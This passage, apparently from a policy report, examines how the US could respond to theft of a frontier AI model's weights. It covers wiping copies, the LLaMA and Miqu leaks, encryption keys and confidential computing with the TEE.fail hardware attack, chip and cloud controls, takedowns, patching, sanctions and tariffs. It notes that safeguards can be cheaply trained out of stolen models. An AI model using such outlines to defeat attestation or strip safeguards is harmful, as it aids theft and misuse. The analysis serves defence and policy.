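Cyber Command has destroyed data abroad before. In 2016 it broke into the Islamic State's media network, deleted files and locked members out of their accounts. The New York Times reported the next year that some of the material had been restored or moved to other servers.

A June 2019 operation against Iran is closer to the example because the target was a state. American hackers wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and officials told the Times two months later that Iran was still trying to recover the information. Iran apparently lacked a good backup. A foreign intelligence service that stole a frontier model would almost certainly back up the weights, and because the weights don't change, even an old backup would still be complete.

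To destroy the copies in the example, American hackers would have to get into the right network, find every machine and backup that held the weights, and delete the weights from all of them at nearly the same time. Any copy on a disconnected drive would survive unless someone could physically reach it. The operation might take months to prepare, and even if it succeeded, the service could restore the model from a surviving backup in an afternoon.

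An operation to destroy the copies could also sacrifice intelligence. If the NSA is already inside the network, it may be able to see what the service is doing with the model and who else gets a copy. Deleting the files would reveal that access and probably end it. Quietly damaging the weights so that the model gave worse answers might go unnoticed for longer, but the service could discover the damage by comparing the files with a backup. An operation therefore makes most sense in the first hours, when there may be only one copy.

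If the copy were on a rented server in an allied country, the local police would be a better choice than Cyber Command. They could seize the machine openly and preserve the evidence, but only if they acted before the thief moved the files.

### Paying for a promise

A criminal gang might offer to delete the weights for money. Paying a ransom is not generally a federal crime, but American sanctions forbid payments to many hacking groups, and the Treasury can penalise a company even if it didn't know whom it was paying.

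Gangs often break promises to delete stolen data. When British police and their partners took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid hackers after a breach in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the data. By May 2025, someone was using the same data to extort money from individual schools.

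A payment might delay the spread of the weights if the gang had not yet sold them and wanted future victims to trust it. It would be foolish to plan on more than a delay, whether the files were in Virginia or abroad. The gang would also learn how much the developer would pay, and a foreign government might offer more.

A foreign government that admitted having the weights could offer to return or delete them as part of a diplomatic deal. Inspectors could not verify the deletion the way they count missiles or seal centrifuges, because they could not search every computer and drawer in a country for a file. Even if the government ordered the deletion in good faith, it might miss a copy that one of its officers had kept.

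### What happened when weights leaked

The two old leaks that RAND counted show how fast weights can spread once they are public.

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On March 3, someone uploaded them as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to one another. A link appeared on the message board 4chan, and by March 4 there were also links to copies on Hugging Face.

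On March 6, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies, and Hugging Face did so. On March 20, Meta complained to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Meta (2023) told GitHub that all or most of the copies users had made of the program also infringed, and by the next day GitHub had applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories.

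The notices worked well against companies that wanted to obey the law, but a torrent has no central host that can delete the file. Analytics India Magazine reported that the file was still available days after the leak, and that the leaker had accidentally left in a unique code meant for tracing leakers. The code might have helped Meta identify the leaker but not recover the weights. In June two senators complained that the full model had become available to "anyone, anywhere in the world" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In July Meta released the weights of its next version, Llama 2, to the public, which left it with little reason to keep pursuing the old ones.

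The second leak occurred around January 28, 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

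The leaked files were quantised, meaning that someone had rounded the weights to make the files smaller. Within days another user had published a version in a larger format, which could not restore the lost precision but made the model easier for others to adapt through further training. One user in the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution* noted that people had already made this conversion several times.

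Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand a takedown. miqudev's page *miqu-1-70b* still offered the original files about a year later, the largest of them 48.8 gigabytes. People also merged Miqu with other models. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes one of the results and warns that it is based on a leaked asset and has no licence.

The LLaMA leak is a better test of takedown notices than the Miqu leak, because Mistral chose not to send any for Miqu. Meta responded within three days and the main websites cooperated, yet LLaMA's weights stayed available. A faster response might have kept them off Hugging Face, but not off the computers of people who had already downloaded the torrent.

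The model in the example would probably spread more slowly if it leaked, because at two terabytes it is about 40 times the size of the largest Miqu file, and hardly anyone could run it at home. But companies and universities could store it easily, and a few dozen copies would make complete destruction very unlikely. If an intelligence service kept the model secret, there would be no public copies to take down.

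### When the stolen file is useless

A developer can undo a theft if the thief took only encrypted weights. Encryption scrambles a file with a secret number called a key. A common kind of key has 256 bits, so there are about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10^51 years to find the right one. Unless the encryption has a flaw, the thief can't recover the weights from the two terabytes of scrambled data.

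The developer can then make the stolen files permanently unreadable by encrypting its own weights again under a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. Nobody has to find the stolen copies, however many there are, because the developer has to destroy only a 32-byte key that it controls. It should first check that the key never leaked and that no old backup still contains it.

This is why the key should not be on the same disk as the weights. The safest arrangement keeps it in special hardware and gives it only to approved machines:

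1. When a server starts, a protected part of its chip calculates a short code from the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs this code with a private key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the code with a list of approved software.
4. If both checks succeed, the key server sends the weights' key in a form that only that chip can read.
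5. The chip decrypts the weights inside memory that the server's administrators can't normally read.

With confidential computing, an intruder who copied the files from storage would get only the encrypted version, and an administrator's stolen password would not be enough to read it.

But the weights must be readable somewhere in the machine whenever the model is running, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. Developers also decrypt the weights to train the model further, test it or convert it to a smaller format, and researchers often want to examine them directly. To get a working model, the intruder in the example must have either copied the weights while they were decrypted or taken the key too.

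Chip makers have made the protected part of the process much larger. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, was its first AI chip with confidential computing, and Microsoft made cloud machines with this protection generally available in September 2024. Each machine had only one H100, while the model in the example needs about 25. A large model also constantly sends data between chips, so the links need protection too. Nvidia added encrypted links in its next generation, Blackwell, and in January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin system would protect a whole rack of 72 chips.

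Developers have moved more cautiously. In May 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were loaded. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for running models this way. Google has gone further by letting some customers run Gemini in their own data centres on protected Blackwell machines, so it doesn't have to trust their staff with readable weights. No leading developer seems to have said publicly that it protects every copy of its best model this way, including the copies its researchers use.

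The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines and used them to defeat the checks on Nvidia's chips as well. The attacker has to open the server and attach a device, so a hacker abroad would need help from someone with physical access, such as a bribed data centre technician. Without attacking the hardware, an intruder could also get a malicious program onto the list of approved software, and the key server would then send it the key.

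## Could the use and spread of a stolen model be limited?

If the thief has readable weights and the government can't destroy every copy, officials can still try to limit what people do with the model. They could restrict the supply of chips, ask websites to take down copies, and help fix the software flaws that attackers would use the model to find. Chip controls would do little against a foreign intelligence service that wants a few copies for its own staff. Fixing flaws would reduce the harm no matter who stole the model, and the developer could start on the day it discovered the theft.

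### What different thieves would do with the model

A state that steals a model usually gains most by keeping it secret. Its hackers can then use abilities that their targets don't know they have, and the developer gets no files or answers to test. A leak would give the model to rival states and might expose the theft, so the intelligence service in the example would have its own reasons to guard its copy. American officials would have less need to stop the model from spreading, but they would have almost no control over how the service used it.

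The model might not stay secret, though. The service might share it with the army or a domestic AI company, and either could leak it. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that China deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. A Chinese service might therefore let a company publish a disguised version of the stolen model.

A criminal gang would want money and could sell either the weights or access to the model. Selling the weights is simple, but every buyer can resell them, so the price would fall quickly. A gang that planned ahead would keep the weights on its own servers and charge for access. Such a business has to advertise, take payments and stay online, which gives investigators several ways to find it. Investigators could also pose as customers and test whether the model is the stolen one.

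An activist might publish the weights to embarrass the developer, or because they believe everyone should have them. There would be no payments to trace, and the harm would be very hard to undo once other people had the complete files. The best time to stop an activist is during the upload, which would take about 44 hours over a home connection but could take only half an hour from a rented server. If agents cut off a home connection after 30 hours, nobody else would have the whole model.

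| Thief | Likely use | Who ends up with the weights | Best chance of limiting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Private use by spies and hackers | A few state bodies, perhaps a domestic company | Fixing flaws in likely targets; limiting chips if the state wants to use the model widely |
| Criminal gang | Selling access or the files | The gang and any buyers | Finding the gang's servers before it sells the files |
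| Activist | Publishing the files | Anyone who wants them | Stopping the upload before one full copy is out |

### How many chips does a thief need?

One running copy of the example's model needs about 16 chips. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights need at least 15 of them. The chips usually come in servers of eight, and two servers would leave about 250 gigabytes for the data the model stores for each conversation. If the thief rounded each weight to a single byte, the model would fit on one server, with little memory left over.

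Those two servers could produce about 200 million tokens a day. That would give a thousand intelligence analysts 200,000 tokens each, which is more text than most people could read in a day. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, so a model that uses all of its trillion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations per token. The servers' sixteen H200s can perform about 16,000 trillion operations a second. If they achieved 30% of that speed, they would produce about 2,400 tokens a second.

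A commercial service would need far more chips. If 10 million customers each used 20,000 tokens a day, the company would need about 1,000 copies of the model running on 16,000 chips, plus extra capacity for busy hours.

Developing new models takes even more chips. Researchers usually compare computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

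#### What chip controls can do

Chip controls can't stop a state from running a stolen model. An intelligence service would need only 16 H100-equivalents to run it. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had about 15 million in January 2026.

China has plenty of chips for that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 by early 2028. The data centre uses Huawei's own chips, so the United States can't cut off its supply by blocking sales of Nvidia's. Judging by speed alone, the site could already run about 5,000 copies of the model in the example.

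The controls have more effect on a thief who wants to serve many customers. Serving 10 million customers would take about a fifth of the Horinger site, and serving 100 million would take more than the whole site. Chinese companies already want those chips for their own models, so using them to run the stolen model would mean giving up other work.

Horinger is also small by American standards, with 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Huawei is short of the fast memory that holds a model's weights while the model runs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028.

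RAND's April 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* argued that America would keep an advantage in total computing capacity even if Chinese models became as good as American ones. A theft would close the gap in model quality overnight. But the computing advantage depends on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028.

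#### What cloud companies could check

A thief without chips could rent them. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost about $35,000 a month, which a successful criminal gang could afford. The gang would also have to train the model to ignore its safeguards, but this is cheap. The House committee says stripping the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

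In May 2026, the essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out that American rules didn't cap how much computing power Chinese customers could rent. Cloud companies didn't publish how much those customers rented. The Commerce Department's November rule now requires licences for some large arrangements, but renting 16 chips falls far below its threshold.

ChinaTalk argues that the government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks, to enforce its chip policy. Cloud companies would find out who owned each new customer and report any that seemed suspicious. This could expose a front company that wanted thousands of chips to run a public service. It would be much less likely to catch a plausible small business renting two servers, because thousands of legitimate start-ups do the same.

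Cloud companies could also search for the stolen files, but checksums would find only unaltered copies, and encryption would hide the files until the model was running. More thorough searches would require inspecting customers' private data, and most customers would object. A tip from the FBI about a particular account would be far more useful, since the company could preserve the evidence and disconnect the servers that day.

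### Taking down published copies

If someone posts the weights on an American website, a copyright notice is the quickest way to get them removed. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a website from liability for its users' infringement if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a valid notice. If the user objects, the site normally restores the files within 14 business days unless the owner sues.

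Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because American copyright protects human authorship and a training program sets the weights automatically. The developer could instead complain about a stolen trade secret, but a federal judge in Massachusetts held in 2018 that the law protecting websites from liability for users' posts also protects them from federal trade secret claims.

These doubts might not matter much in practice. Hugging Face and GitHub both acted on Meta's complaints about LLaMA in 2023. A company that depends on AI developers has little reason to defend a stolen frontier model. Most large cloud companies forbid illegal content in their contracts and could close an account without waiting for a court order.

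Keeping the model off those sites would be harder. A site can automatically block a file it has already removed, but not an altered version of it. The House committee warns that people can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee was writing about Chinese models, but people could do the same with a stolen American one.

Torrents have no host to notify, and downloaders can find each other through a directory spread across their own computers. The developer could get links removed from websites and search engines, and could join the torrent to record the internet addresses of people sharing the file. The developer couldn't ruin the download by sending bad pieces, because the software checks each piece and discards any that don't match.

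Foreign hosts answer to their own governments. Whether Alibaba removed the files from ModelScope, its model-hosting site, would probably depend on what the Chinese government wanted. A host in Germany or Japan would be more likely to cooperate, though the developer might need a local court order.

Takedowns would therefore keep the model away from casual users and from companies that want to obey the law. That could prevent much misuse, since someone who can't find a link may give up. Someone able to attack a power company could find a torrent of the model, but would still need a server or two to run it.

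### How long would the advantage last?

A stolen model loses value as others build better and cheaper ones. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 on the stolen model today would cost someone with an up-to-date model about 28 cents after six months and 8 cents after a year.

Estimates of this decline vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices for a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test. Even at 5-fold, the price would halve about every five months. A thief could also make the stolen model cheaper to run, so the gap would widen more slowly than prices fall. But a company that planned to make money from the model would probably have less than a year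 to do so.

An intelligence service would care less about price than about when everyone else could get an equally capable model. The House committee gives an example from September 2026, when an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete working attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Anyone who stole Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement would have had about five months before attackers could download something comparable for free.

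The five-month figure is one result for one skill, and the gap may be longer for other abilities. However, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that even open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. A stolen frontier model would therefore probably give an advantage for between five months and a year. Stealing the model before its release would extend that advantage by however long the developer had planned to keep it private.

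If comparable weights became freely available on day 150 of the example, the thief's special advantage from the copy would last only about four months after the developer discovered the theft. Any measure that takes longer, such as a prosecution, would come too late to reduce that advantage.

The estimate also depends on how Chinese companies catch up. If American developers managed to block distillation, open-weight models might fall further behind, and a stolen model would keep its value for longer. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model, because they can't send it questions.

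#### What if the model speeds up AI research?

The advantage might not fade if the thief used the model to develop better ones. In their May 2026 letter to the White House (Rep. Latta's office, 2026), the House members asked officials to watch for models that help build their successors. They warned that such models could "magnify model-weight security risks" and leave less time to respond.

Suppose a foreign AI company is six months behind the developer and both progress at the same rate. If the company uses the stolen model only to answer customers' questions, its own models will be as good in six months, and the copy will then be worth very little. But if the stolen model speeds up the company's research by 50%, its own models will be as good as the stolen one in four months. After a year, the company will have made 18 months of progress and caught up with the developer.

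This assumes the developer's pace stays the same, but its research should speed up too, because it has the same model and will soon have a better one. The company using the stolen model might then stay behind, but by less than it would have been without the theft. Even after the stolen model became obsolete, the company would keep what it had learned from using it.

The size of this effect depends on what limits AI research. If the main limit is a shortage of good engineers, thousands of copies of the stolen model could help enormously. If the main limit is the number of chips available for experiments, the company will have many more ideas than it can test. OpenAI's estimated capacity is about 21 times that of the whole Horinger site.

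This makes chip controls more important after the theft of a model that is good at AI research. The controls couldn't stop the company from running the model, but they could limit how many copies the company ran and how many of the copies' ideas it tested. They might not be enough, because a government could give one company most of the country's best chips, and a capable model might find ways to learn more from smaller experiments. The estimate of five months to a year is therefore much less reliable for such a model than for one whose main value is in hacking.

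### Fixing what the model would find

The developer still has its own copy of the model and can use it to search for the same software flaws as the thief and help fix them. Hacking is probably the stolen model's most immediate danger. According to the House members' letter, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of those flaws were still unpatched when the company announced the model.

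Searching for flaws with the original model works because two copies of a model tend to find similar ones. They won't find exactly the same flaws, since a model's answers vary between attempts, but repeating the search helps. If each search of a program has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular flaw, ten independent searches would find it with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and thirty would find it 99.9% of the time. A developer with hundreds of thousands of chips can run far more searches than a thief with 16. The thief might do better than this suggests by training the copy specifically to hack.

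A thief has to find just one flaw that a target hasn't fixed, while defenders also have to get the flaws they find fixed. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the software's maker, and write and test a fix, and then millions of users have to install it. The number of fixes is already very large. The CyberWire reported that Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July 2026 monthly update.

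Releasing a fix can also help the thief, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. A strong model could do this in minutes. Software makers should therefore send fixes for the worst flaws to as many users as possible at once, preferably through automatic updates.

Some organisations can't patch their systems quickly. A power company, for example, may have to test a fix on old equipment first or wait for a planned shutdown. In the meantime, it could disconnect the vulnerable machine from the internet or turn off the affected feature. The House members asked the government to help such organisations test fixes and apply temporary protections, and to encourage AI developers to give the maintainers of widely used free software early and cheap access to their models. They also asked whether current law would be enough if an attack was imminent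 and "involuntary patching" became necessary. The FBI did not patch the servers in its 2021 clean-up of Exchange servers.

#### Whom to warn

The government should warn the organisations the thief is most likely to attack. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, these would probably include federal agencies, defence contractors, telephone companies and utilities. A criminal gang would be more interested in banks and hospitals. A useful warning would cover what the model can do, which products to fix or disconnect first, and what signs of an attack to look for.

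The House committee cites public reports that an attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in autumn 2026. The attacker didn't need to steal the model, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

An intelligence service could learn from a public warning that its theft had been discovered. In the first days, officials might therefore prefer to warn a few hundred organisations privately, or issue urgent advice about particular flaws without explaining why. The secrecy would be hard to maintain for long, and the people who run hospitals and power stations are more likely to interrupt their work to act on a warning if they know the reason for it.

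Fixing software would not protect against a model's other dangerous abilities. If the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, officials would need to warn companies that make custom DNA so they could screen orders more carefully.

### What has the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse done?

The government now has a central office for reports of flaws that AI finds. President Trump's June 2 order told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA to set it up by July 2, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House (2026) announced the office in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and prioritising flaws from several industries.

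Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials said it would prevent duplicate work on the same flaws, check that reported flaws were real, and bring together government and industry engineers to fix the most urgent ones. They also planned to use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws. They were still building a way to distribute details of the flaws without leaking them.

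On August 14 CISA and the Treasury launched the software that handles incoming reports, which Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes. A report goes through these steps:

1. A company or researcher submits a flaw.
2. Gold Eagle removes duplicates and helps check whether the flaw is real.
3. If the report meets CISA's requirements, it opens a case in VINCE, an older system that CISA uses to coordinate fixes.
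4. The people on the case work out a fix and decide when to disclose the flaw.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) adds that only selected reports go on to VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs.

After a theft, the developer could use the original model to search widely used software for flaws and send thousands of findings to one place, instead of looking for the right contact at each software maker. Gold Eagle could compare them with flaws that other people had reported and pass on the most dangerous ones first. The developer would have to explain why the reports were urgent, and officials would need to withhold that explanation from most of the people working on the fixes.

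Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported in August that several experts considered the government's promises for the clearinghouse overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. That help would still matter if a stolen model suddenly made thousands of flaws urgent.

Participation is voluntary, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and some companies may hold back. In *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that it wasn't clear what protection companies would get for reporting flaws, especially ones with no fix yet. K&L Gates advised its clients to consider whether regulators might use the information they report.

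The White House has a similar worry. A senior official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the 2015 information-sharing act lapse. The act's expiry date has since moved from September to December. The Treasury also did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Gold Eagle was still operating in October, when CISA's Chris Butera discussed in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026) how it coordinated the search for flaws. The government seems to have published no count of the flaws Gold Eagle has helped fix, so outsiders can't tell whether it is faster than the old system. Later that month, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the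 agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving for a new job in November. Her successor may have had only a few weeks to get to know the software makers whose help CISA would need after a theft in December.

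## What pressure could be put on a foreign government that held the weights?

Fixing software flaws limits what a foreign state can do with a stolen model. The US government could also try to influence the state's decisions through diplomacy, sanctions, trade measures or threats against its AI projects. Such pressure almost certainly wouldn't bring the weights back, because nobody could check that the state had deleted its last copy. But it might discourage the state from using the model openly or from stealing the next one.

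### Protests, expulsions and joint statements

Once the president was confident enough to blame a particular government, the State Department could summon that government's ambassador the same day. A private protest is easy to make and need not reveal how American agencies found out. Officials can also use it to warn what would happen if the model were used in an attack on, say, American power stations. If the thief is Chinese, the two governments already have a channel for such a talk. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry urged Washington to make good use of a bilateral dialogue on AI, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

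Expelling diplomats is a stronger and more public step, and the other government usually responds in kind. In April 2021 the Biden administration expelled ten Russian officials, partly over the SolarWinds hack, and Russia expelled ten Americans. In July 2020 the Trump administration closed China's consulate in Houston, which it linked to the theft of American research, and China closed the American consulate in Chengdu. Expelling intelligence officers makes it harder for their service to recruit employees at AI companies, but it would not affect the intruder in the example, who never had to enter the country.

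An accusation is stronger when allies join it. In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain, NATO and others criticised China over the hacking of Microsoft Exchange servers. NATO had never before publicly criticised China over hacking, but the statement came without sanctions, and Chinese state hackers later broke into American telephone companies. After a theft of weights, a joint statement would be most useful if the allies who signed it also told their cloud companies not to host the stolen model.

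### Sanctions for stolen secrets

The president could impose financial sanctions under two laws, and both have seldom served to punish the theft of secrets.

The older law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a serious foreign threat freeze property and forbid transactions. President Obama used it in April 2015 to issue Executive Order 13694, which authorises sanctions for hacking from abroad. One ground is the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, if it significantly threatens American security or the economy. An intelligence service that plans to keep the stolen model fits this ground less well than a company that plans to sell it. But a January 2025 amendment added unauthorised access to an American's computer as a ground, if it contributes to a similar threat, so the intelligence service in the example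 should qualify too.

The Treasury has listed many hackers under this order, but few for stealing research or trade secrets. The Mabna Institute, an Iranian organisation listed in March 2018 for stealing research from universities, is one of the few clear cases.

Congress then passed a law specifically about stolen trade secrets, the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*. It requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year on foreigners involved in such thefts. To be sanctioned, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), a foreigner must have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of an American's trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed to a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely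 to cause one. If the foreigner is an organisation, the president must then impose at least five of twelve sanctions, such as freezing its property, adding it to the Entity List or banning American investment in it. The act also covers anyone who gave the thief significant support.

The weights of a frontier model would surely meet those conditions. But the duty to impose sanctions begins only after the president identifies a culprit, and no president did so in the act's first three years. The State Department has since used the act twice.

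The first case came in February 2026, after Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools and sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero. The State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding point out that the act therefore applies to people who buy stolen technology as well as those who take it.

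The second case is closer to the theft of a model. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected with Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), they were Ding's company Zhisuan, a start-up programme called MiraclePlus that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, freezes the property of MiraclePlus's investment funds and cuts them off from American loans, banking, currency trading and investment, though Americans may still import goods from them.

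By then a judge had overturned Ding's espionage convictions, and the Justice Department is appealing. The 2022 act requires no jury and no proof that the thief meant to help a foreign government, so officials could still penalise Ding's backers. But the sanctions came nearly 34 months after Google discovered the main theft, and a stolen model would be worthless after that long.

Sanctions of either kind would hardly affect an intelligence service, which doesn't keep its money in US banks. But they would hurt an AI company that received the model from the service and wanted foreign investors, customers who pay in dollars, or a listing on a Western stock exchange.

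#### The exemption for informational materials

Since 1988, Congress has barred presidents from using the emergency powers to block the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. A 1994 amendment extended the exemption to any format or medium. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked President Trump's attempts to restrict the video app TikTok.

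The exemption doesn't protect a thief's bank account. It could matter if the government tried to stop Americans from downloading a stolen model posted abroad, because a court might decide that weights are informational material. The exemption excludes some exports covered by security controls, but that exclusion would be harder to invoke now that BIS has removed weights from its control list.

The exemption probably doesn't cover paying a foreign company to answer questions with the stolen model. The Treasury has long held that it covers only works that already exist when the deal is made, and the model would generate its answers afterwards. The 2022 act relies on the same emergency powers to freeze property, so the same argument would probably arise there.

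### Tariffs and the price of using them

Tariffs would cost a large exporting country far more than sanctions on a few companies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows them in response to unfair foreign practices. The first Trump administration used it in 2018 to impose tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of Chinese goods, after an investigation found that the Chinese government supported the hacking of American companies, among other ways of obtaining technology. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers don't authorise tariffs, so a president would probably have to use section 301 or a similar law.

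Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a narrower trade law, is poorly suited to AI. It lets the International Trade Commission block imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets, but a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet. The commission could perhaps block a robot that contained the stolen model, but not a website that offered access to it.

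The US government can also refuse to buy AI from the country's companies. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI, an order China's commerce ministry called discriminatory, Beijing Review reported. If a Chinese company released the stolen model under a new name, the order would already bar those agencies from using it.

All of these measures invite retaliation, and China is better able to retaliate than most countries. Its threat to cut exports of rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics, helped bring about the 2025 trade truce. Washington has since been careful. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had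 delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. The October sanctions show that the administration will still act against a start-up and its investors, but action against one of China's leading AI companies is much less certain.

### Did the 2015 understanding work?

The United States once persuaded China to promise restraint in hacking. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to hold regular meetings between ministers. The understanding was not a treaty and set no penalties for breaking it. It didn't forbid ordinary espionage, which both countries practise.

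Intrusions did fall. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a study by the security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that it believed were based in China. FireEye saw about 60 break-ins by these groups in one month in early 2013, and fewer than 10 a month by May 2016.

But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. This leaves at least three explanations:

- American pressure worked, but before the understanding. Prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.
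- Xi had his own reasons. He was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which included soldiers who hacked companies for private profit.
- The hackers became harder to see. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, and China was moving work from noisy army units to more skilful groups linked to its Ministry of State Security.

These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the fall. The timing gives some support to the first, since FireEye saw the sharpest drop in the months just before the summit, when the threat of sanctions was in the news. Later events support the third. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported Chinese attempts to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the announcement. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long campaign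 against companies that manage other firms' computers, and American officials said China had broken its promise.

So a believable threat of sanctions may have reduced commercial hacking for a year or two. But the understanding would not have covered the theft in the example, because an intelligence service that stole a model for its own analysts would not be doing it to help a company. Washington would also struggle to propose a wider ban, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum orders American agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI, and a promise never to steal models for national security purposes would bind the NSA too.

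### What Congress proposed in 2026

Three bills introduced in 2026 deal with foreign copying of American models, but all three are about distillation, not stolen files. None appears to have become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status | Does it cover stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House) | Publish a list of attackers; require a vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List; allow asset freezes | Committee approved it 43–0 in April; apparently not passed | Not directly, in the version introduced |
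| BLADE Act (Senate) | Publish a list; require export controls and financial sanctions against those on it | Introduced in August | No, distillation only |
| Bill on federal guidance | Issue guidance on distillation attacks; bring companies together on cyber defence | Announced in October | No, distillation only |
| House committees' report | Recommend ways to "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" | Published in November; no legal force | Mainly about distillation |

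The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) has made the most progress. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the committee vote was unanimous. On November 15, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

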